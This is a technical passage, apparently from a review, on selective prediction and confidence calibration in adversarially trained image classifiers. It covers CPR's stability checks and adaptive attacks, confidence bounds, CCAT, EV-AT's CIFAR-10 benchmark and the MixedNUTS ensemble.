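Stability-based selection takes extra computing time. CPR uses ten PGD steps, each with a forward and a backward pass through the network, plus two forward passes to compare the labels. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward one, each answer takes about 32 times as long as an ordinary prediction. CARL needs only one forward pass.

A short search can also miss a change of label, which weakens only one of the two guarantees. If a prediction is stable within 2ε of the original, there is no change nearby to find, so even a weak search accepts every altered copy. But the protection against wrong answers holds only if the search finds any change that exists. A certificate has the opposite weakness, since it may reject a stable prediction after a small perturbation, and a combined model then passes the image to the standard network.

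Attackers can exploit the search itself. CPR's search is deterministic, so an attacker with a copy of the network knows which point T(z) the program will compare with each altered image z. For each wrong class j, Chen and colleagues therefore looked for the altered image that maximises

log p_j(z) + log p_j(T(z))

This favours images that the network misclassifies in the same way before and after the search, so the error passes the check. The search has no simple gradient, so the attack approximates the gradient.

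AutoAttack does not target the selector, so it makes CPR look safer than it is. With TRADES on CIFAR-10, CPR avoided wrong answers on 61.5% of images under AutoAttack and 57.2% under the adaptive attack. On SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, the figures were 71.1% and 62.9%.

An attacker may also want only to make the model abstain. On CIFAR-10, the most effective way to do this was to lower the network's confidence so that the program's own search would change the label. When abstentions also counted as failures, CPR with TRADES withstood attack on only 45.9% of images. So for roughly one image in nine, the attacker could stop the model from answering but could not get a wrong answer accepted.

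## Which losses reduce confidence in wrong answers?

Searching the perturbation ball around every input takes time, so many users would rather reject answers with low confidence. This works only if the network is less confident when it is wrong. Plain adversarial training discourages highly confident errors but does much less about errors with low confidence. Later methods train the network to give low confidence on perturbed images, or to lower its scores for wrong classes. None of them is designed to make wrong answers easier to change with small perturbations, and a wrong answer can become less confident while remaining just as hard to change.

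### A limit on confident errors

Wu, Jang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training*, proved that a network with a low adversarial training loss can make few confident errors near the data. Let R be the average, over all images, of the highest cross-entropy in the perturbation ball. For any probability p, the share of images with some point in the ball where a wrong class has a probability of p or more is at most

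R / ( −log(1 − p) )

If a wrong class has a probability of at least p, the true label has a probability of at most 1 − p, so the loss on that image is at least −log(1 − p). By Markov's inequality, if the average loss is R, the share of images with a loss of at least t is at most R/t.

Every error has p_y ≤ 1/2, so the limit for errors of any confidence is R/0.693. Wu and colleagues showed that this limit cannot be improved without further assumptions. The table gives the limits for two values of R.

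| Probability of the wrong class | Limit if R = 0.35 | Limit if R = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 or more | 7.6% | 21.7% |
| 0.9 or more | 15.2% | 43.4% |
| 0.5 or more | 50.5% | No limit |

Low-confidence errors can persist because each adds little to the total loss. A near tie adds about 0.69, while an error that gives the wrong class a probability of 0.99 adds at least 4.6. The same total loss can therefore come from more than six times as many near ties as confident errors. A network also has to reach a low R on new images, whereas training lowers the loss only on a finite set of examples.

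The limit depends on cross-entropy growing without bound. With the squared loss (1 − p_y)², the limit is R/p², which falls only to R as p approaches 1, so it gives no special protection against extremely confident errors. The same argument gives R/p for the soft error weight. By contrast, MART's boosted cross-entropy adds a second term that grows with the probability of the most probable wrong class.

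The result covers both stable and fragile confident errors, but gives little protection against a stable error with a probability of 0.45.

Wu and colleagues proposed rejecting any answer whose confidence is below a threshold. They also proposed a repair, which searches a small ball around the input for a nearby point z where the network is more confident, and uses the label there. It maximises

(largest class probability at z) − λ · (distance from the input to z)

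where λ sets the cost of moving. In tests on the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained, confidence separated right from wrong answers well for small perturbations. As the perturbation limit approached 0.03, close to the standard 8/255, the network lost control of confident errors.

### Less confident, but not always more discerning

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 robust networks from RobustBench with conventionally trained networks of the same architectures. It defined overconfidence as a network's average confidence in its wrong answers. The robust networks were consistently less overconfident, even on unperturbed images. Under a PGD attack, the conventional CIFAR-10 networks were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

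However, robust networks are also less confident when they are right. A user who rejects answers below a confidence threshold needs a gap in confidence between right and wrong answers, and lowering confidence in both may not create one. Confidence distinguished right from wrong answers about equally well in robust and conventional networks on unperturbed images, under Square Attack (the random search in AutoAttack), and on images with ordinary corruptions such as noise or blur. Grabinski and colleagues suspect that adversarially trained networks overfit to the kind of attack used in training.

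A network's design may also affect its confidence. A network with learnable activation functions, and another with a different method of shrinking its feature maps, were less confident in wrong answers but stayed confident in right ones. This is weak evidence about either design because it comes from only a few networks.

### CCAT: be unsure about perturbed images

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), by Stutz and colleagues, changes the target for perturbed images. In plain adversarial training, the target gives the true label probability 1 however large the perturbation is. CCAT uses that target for the unperturbed image but shifts it towards equal probabilities for all classes as the perturbation grows. With ten classes, a target halfway between the two gives the true label 0.55 and every other class 0.05. The user then rejects answers with low confidence.

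This target does not depend on the network's own answer. If the network misclassifies a photograph of a truck as a ship, a consistency term would train it to predict "ship" on the perturbed copy too, whereas under CCAT a confident "ship" raises the loss on both images. The hope is that learning to give low confidence away from the data will also lower the network's confidence under kinds of attack that were not used in training.

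A drawback of CCAT is that it also lowers the network's confidence on images it could classify correctly. Chen and colleagues tested CCAT on MNIST with perturbations of up to 0.4 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The network rejected only 1.82% of unperturbed test images, and its robust accuracy was 75.50% by a measure that does not count rejecting a perturbed image as a failure. But for 99.30% of test images, the network rejected at least one version perturbed by no more than 0.02, a twentieth of the limit.

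This matters little if a person can check rejected images at leisure, but much more if the system has to act at once.

### EV-AT: evidence for each class

Evidential Adversarial Training (EV-AT) changes what the network outputs. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, built it to keep a network's uncertainty reliable under attack. For each class c, the network gives an amount of evidence e_c, which is never negative. Adding 1 gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities:

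α_c = e_c + 1

S = α_1 + … + α_K

p_c = α_c / S

Here p_c is the average probability of class c under that distribution, and the model predicts the class with the highest p_c. The total S measures how concentrated the distribution is. With no evidence, every α_c is 1 and the classes are equally likely. If there are three classes, 9 units of evidence for "ship" and none for the others give "ship" a probability of 10/12, or 0.83. With 90 units, the probability is 0.98.

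In the paper, the program measures uncertainty as the entropy of these probabilities, −Σ p_c log p_c, and rejects an answer whose entropy exceeds a threshold.

The training loss has two parts:

L_EV(α, y) + β · D( log α(x), log α(x′) )

The first part, the evidence loss, applies to the unperturbed image. It consists of a fit to the true label and a penalty on evidence for wrong classes:

L_EV = −log( α_y / S ) + λ · KL( Dir(α̃) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1) )

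The fit term is the cross-entropy of the average probabilities, although the paper's list of settings instead gives the expected negative log-likelihood, which penalises strong wrong evidence somewhat more. In the penalty, α̃ is a copy of α with the evidence for the true label removed. The penalty is therefore zero when all the evidence supports the true label, and it grows with evidence for any other class. The weight λ rises during training to at most 0.1.

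The second part, robust evidence alignment, is a consistency term that compares the logarithms of the Dirichlet parameters α_c on the image and its perturbed copy, which captures relative changes in evidence. Its divergence D is a variant of the KL divergence called Improved KL. If no log α_c changes by more than d, then S changes by a factor of at most e^d, and each class probability by at most e^(2d). At d = 0.1, these factors are 1.11 and 1.22.

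The attack that produces x′ also differs from the usual one because it maximises D. It runs PGD from a random starting point to search for the perturbation that most distorts the evidence, whether or not the predicted label changes. Like the attack in TRADES, it does not use the true label.

### The EV-AT benchmark

Sournac and colleagues compared EV-AT with six other methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used a WideResNet-34-10 and a smaller PreActResNet-18, four kinds of data augmentation, and three training runs per setting. They tested the networks on unperturbed, attacked and corrupted images. They cite MART as related work but did not test it.

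Four of the six baselines are variants of plain adversarial training or TRADES. AT-AWP and TRADES-AWP add adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs the network's parameters as well as its inputs during training. IKL-AT uses the Improved KL divergence in its consistency term, and TRADES-EMFF combines evidence from several sets of image features.

Two measures describe how useful a network's uncertainty is. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen error has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct answer, so 50% is no better than guessing. AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve, is the share of all images that are both accepted and wrong, averaged over every level of coverage, so lower is better. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for the larger network with Cutout, an augmentation that masks part of each training image. The AUGRC column averages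 the scores on unperturbed images and on images attacked with AutoAttack.

| Method | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | AUROC, unperturbed | AUROC, 100-step PGD | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 84.42% | 52.07% | 85.76% | 77.65% | 7.64% |
| AT-AWP | 82.65% | 52.70% | 83.02% | 76.16% | 8.12% |
| TRADES | 85.63% | 53.28% | 81.42% | 78.48% | 7.89% |
| TRADES-AWP | 85.40% | 56.39% | 79.91% | 77.35% | 7.37% |
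| IKL-AT | 82.67% | 55.85% | 77.48% | 75.20% | 8.43% |
| TRADES-EMFF | 87.04% | 51.81% | 82.16% | 78.20% | 7.98% |
| EV-AT | 87.37% | 56.49% | 83.28% | 79.28% | 6.53% |

AT-AWP, TRADES, TRADES-AWP and IKL-AT all have higher robust accuracy than plain adversarial training, but on unperturbed images their confidence separates correct from wrong predictions less well. The trade-off is clearest for IKL-AT, which gains 3.8 points of robust accuracy and loses 8.3 points of AUROC. Averaged over the four augmentations, its combined natural and robust accuracy is better than that of plain adversarial training (69.90% against 68.05%), but its AUGRC is worse (8.00% against 7.85%).

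With AugMix, another augmentation, the share of images whose predictions could be accepted under AutoAttack, while keeping errors to 5% of accepted predictions, was only 26% for TRADES-AWP, 23% for IKL-AT and 18% for TRADES-EMFF.

EV-AT has the best AUGRC for this network with all four augmentations, averaging 6.52%, compared with 7.68% for TRADES-AWP, the best baseline. Much of this lead comes from making fewer errors, because AUGRC depends on accuracy as well as ranking. If q is the error rate and A is the AUROC, then

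AUGRC = q²/2 + q(1 − q)(1 − A)

AUGRC is the chance that, of two images drawn at random, the first is misclassified and still passes a threshold set at the second one's uncertainty. If both are misclassified, the first passes half the time. If only the first is misclassified, it passes when it is wrongly ranked as less uncertain than the second.

On unperturbed images with Cutout, EV-AT's AUGRC is 2.64%, against 3.09% for plain adversarial training. If EV-AT's confidence separated correct from wrong answers as well as plain adversarial training's does, the formula would give 2.37%. Averaged over unperturbed images and AutoAttack, plain adversarial training has the higher AUROC with three of the four augmentations. EV-AT is therefore more accurate, but its confidence is not generally better at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones.

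The result also depends on the attack. EV-AT's AUROC is 96.12% under AutoAttack but 79.28% under PGD. This is probably because AutoAttack returns a perturbed image only when it finds an error, so the remaining correct answers keep the confidence they have on unperturbed images. PGD perturbs every image, which makes correct answers less certain too. EV-AT still has the highest AUROC in the table under PGD, by 0.8 points. But none of these attacks is designed to find wrong answers that the threshold will accept, so an attack that was might do better.

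EV-AT's lead is less consistent in other settings. On CIFAR-100 with the larger network and basic augmentation, IKL-AT had a higher average accuracy than EV-AT (47.93% against 46.93%) and a lower AUGRC (17.52% against 18.02%). On CIFAR-10 with the smaller network, plain adversarial training had a lower AUGRC than EV-AT with two of the four augmentations.

The choice of uncertainty score also made some difference. When every network used entropy, EV-AT's AUGRC on unperturbed images with Cutout was 2.85%, rather than the 2.64% in the main comparison, which appears to have used a different score for EV-AT. EV-AT still led overall, with an average AUGRC of 7.99% across unperturbed images and the PGD attack, compared with 8.49% for TRADES-AWP.

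### Can alignment preserve a confident error?

Like the consistency term in TRADES, alignment can protect a wrong answer as well as a right one. Sournac and colleagues want the network's uncertainty to rise when a perturbation causes an error, but this does not cover errors the network already made before the attack. Only the evidence loss acts against those errors.

Suppose the classes are "truck", "ship" and "aeroplane", and the photograph shows a truck. Suppose also that the network gives the same output for the image and its perturbed copy, so the alignment term is zero. The table gives the evidence loss for four possible outputs, using the formula above with λ = 0.1.

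| Evidence for truck, ship, aeroplane | Probability of "ship" | Fit to the label | Weighted penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 90, 0 | 0.98 | 4.53 | 0.64 | 5.17 |
| 0, 9, 0 | 0.83 | 2.48 | 0.23 | 2.71 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 9, 0, 0 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |

The loss is lowest for the right answer, higher when the network gives no evidence, and highest for a confident mistake. If the network cannot learn that the photograph shows a truck, it can still lower the loss by removing its evidence for "ship". Most of this effect comes from the term that measures fit to the label, though, and in the second row the penalty adds less than a tenth to that term.

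Alignment helps when the network removes its evidence for the wrong class on both copies of the input, because the alignment term then adds no penalty and spreads the correction across the perturbation ball. It hurts when the network removes that evidence on only one copy, because the outputs then differ and the alignment term rises. A confident error therefore tends to persist or disappear across the whole ball.

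The robustness guarantee for correct answers also applies to wrong ones. If an attack changes each log α by at most d, a label cannot change when its α is more than e^(2d) times that of its strongest rival. If the model wrongly predicts "ship" with 9 units of evidence and has none for any other label, the ratio is 10, so the prediction cannot change if d is below 1.15. With 1 unit of evidence, the ratio is 2 and the limit falls to 0.35. Reducing wrong evidence could therefore make some errors easier to reverse, but better alignment has the opposite effect because it makes d smaller.

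The experiments suggest that the evidence loss helps but does not solve the problem. With AugMix, replacing the evidence loss with cross-entropy lowered AUROC on unperturbed images from 83.60% to 79.89%, but this replaced both the fit term and the penalty, so it does not isolate the penalty's effect. Varying only λ comes closer to isolating it. Ranking on unperturbed and corrupted images improved as λ rose, while robust accuracy was highest at intermediate values.

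Plain adversarial training, which compares perturbed images with their true labels, still reached 84.64% with AugMix. With each of the four augmentations, plain adversarial training and AT-AWP both ranked errors on unperturbed images better than TRADES, TRADES-AWP, IKL-AT and TRADES-EMFF, which all use a consistency term without the true label. This would be expected if such a term makes networks more confident in their mistakes, although the methods also differ in other ways.

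A comparison of attacks for EV-AT supports the same conclusion. Replacing the attack on evidence with the usual attack on cross-entropy, which uses the true label, raised AUROC on unperturbed images from 83.60% to 86.87% and improved average AUGRC from 6.67% to 6.38%, but lowered robust accuracy from 56.15% to 54.89%. The attack on evidence therefore improved robustness but worsened the ranking it was meant to protect.

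Without AWP, EV-AT's AUGRC was 8.21%, worse than the 7.93% of plain adversarial training, so its advantage comes from combining evidence with AWP.

None of these results counts the errors that are both confident and stable, and the standard AutoAttack evaluation cannot test for them.

### Low confidence or low stability?

Whether a loss should penalise confidence or stability in wrong answers depends on how the user decides which answers to reject. In the earlier example of two networks that mistook a truck for a ship, a confidence threshold of 0.6 rejects the stable error (confidence 0.45) and accepts the fragile one (0.99), while a stability check does the reverse. Penalising confidence would therefore help a user who applies a confidence threshold, and penalising stability would help one who checks stability.

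Applying a confidence threshold takes only one pass through the network, but an attacker can try to raise a wrong answer's confidence above the threshold. The bound from Wu and colleagues limits how often this can succeed on average, but doesn't rule it out for a given image. A thorough and wide enough stability check prevents such attacks from succeeding whenever the original prediction is correct, but it takes longer.

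A user could apply both rules and accept only answers that are confident and stable, but this would also reject every correct answer that fails either test. Either kind of penalty would then remove some of the remaining errors.

### MixedNUTS: let confidence choose the network

In existing robust networks, the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers may already be large enough to be useful. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used it in *MixedNUTS* without further training. They observed that many robust networks have a much larger confidence margin, the gap between their two highest probabilities, when they are right than when they are wrong. Even under attack, a correct answer typically has a larger margin than a wrong answer on an unperturbed image.

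MixedNUTS averages the probabilities of a robust network and a more accurate standard one:

p_mixed = w · p_robust + (1 − w) · p_standard

where w is between 1/2 and 1. Standard networks are often extremely confident when an attack fools them, so the method first replaces the standard network's output with probability 1 for its chosen class. The robust network's label then wins whenever its margin exceeds (1 − w)/w. At w = 0.8, for example, that threshold is 0.25. Below it, the standard network can overrule the robust one.

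MixedNUTS transforms the robust network's logits to widen the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers. It rescales them to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, adds a constant, pushes low values towards zero, raises the result to a power, and multiplies by another constant. With a power of 3, logits of 2 and 1 become 8 and 1, so the gap between them grows from 1 to 7. Logits of 1 and 0.8 become 1 and 0.51, so their gap grows from 0.2 to 0.49. The transformation almost never changes the predicted label, but it gives confident answers far more influence than less confident ones.

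Bai and colleagues choose the settings that let the smallest share of the robust network's errors on unperturbed images pass the margin threshold. They also require a chosen share of its correct answers under attack to pass. Gradient descent cannot minimise a direct count of confident errors like this one, but there are only three parameters and w to set, so a laptop can try 512 combinations in under ten seconds once the attacks have run. Attacking 1,000 CIFAR-100 images took about an hour on one graphics processor.

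On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS's natural accuracy was 7.86 points higher than that of the best single robust network at the time, and its robust accuracy was 0.87 points lower. The robustness tests included AutoAttack and attacks adapted to the combined model.

The method corrects a stable error only if the robust network has low confidence in it and the standard network classifies the input correctly, so confident stable errors remain. As with selection by stability, an attacker can force a switch to the standard network. To prevent this, the margin on a correct answer has to stay above the threshold throughout the perturbation ball.
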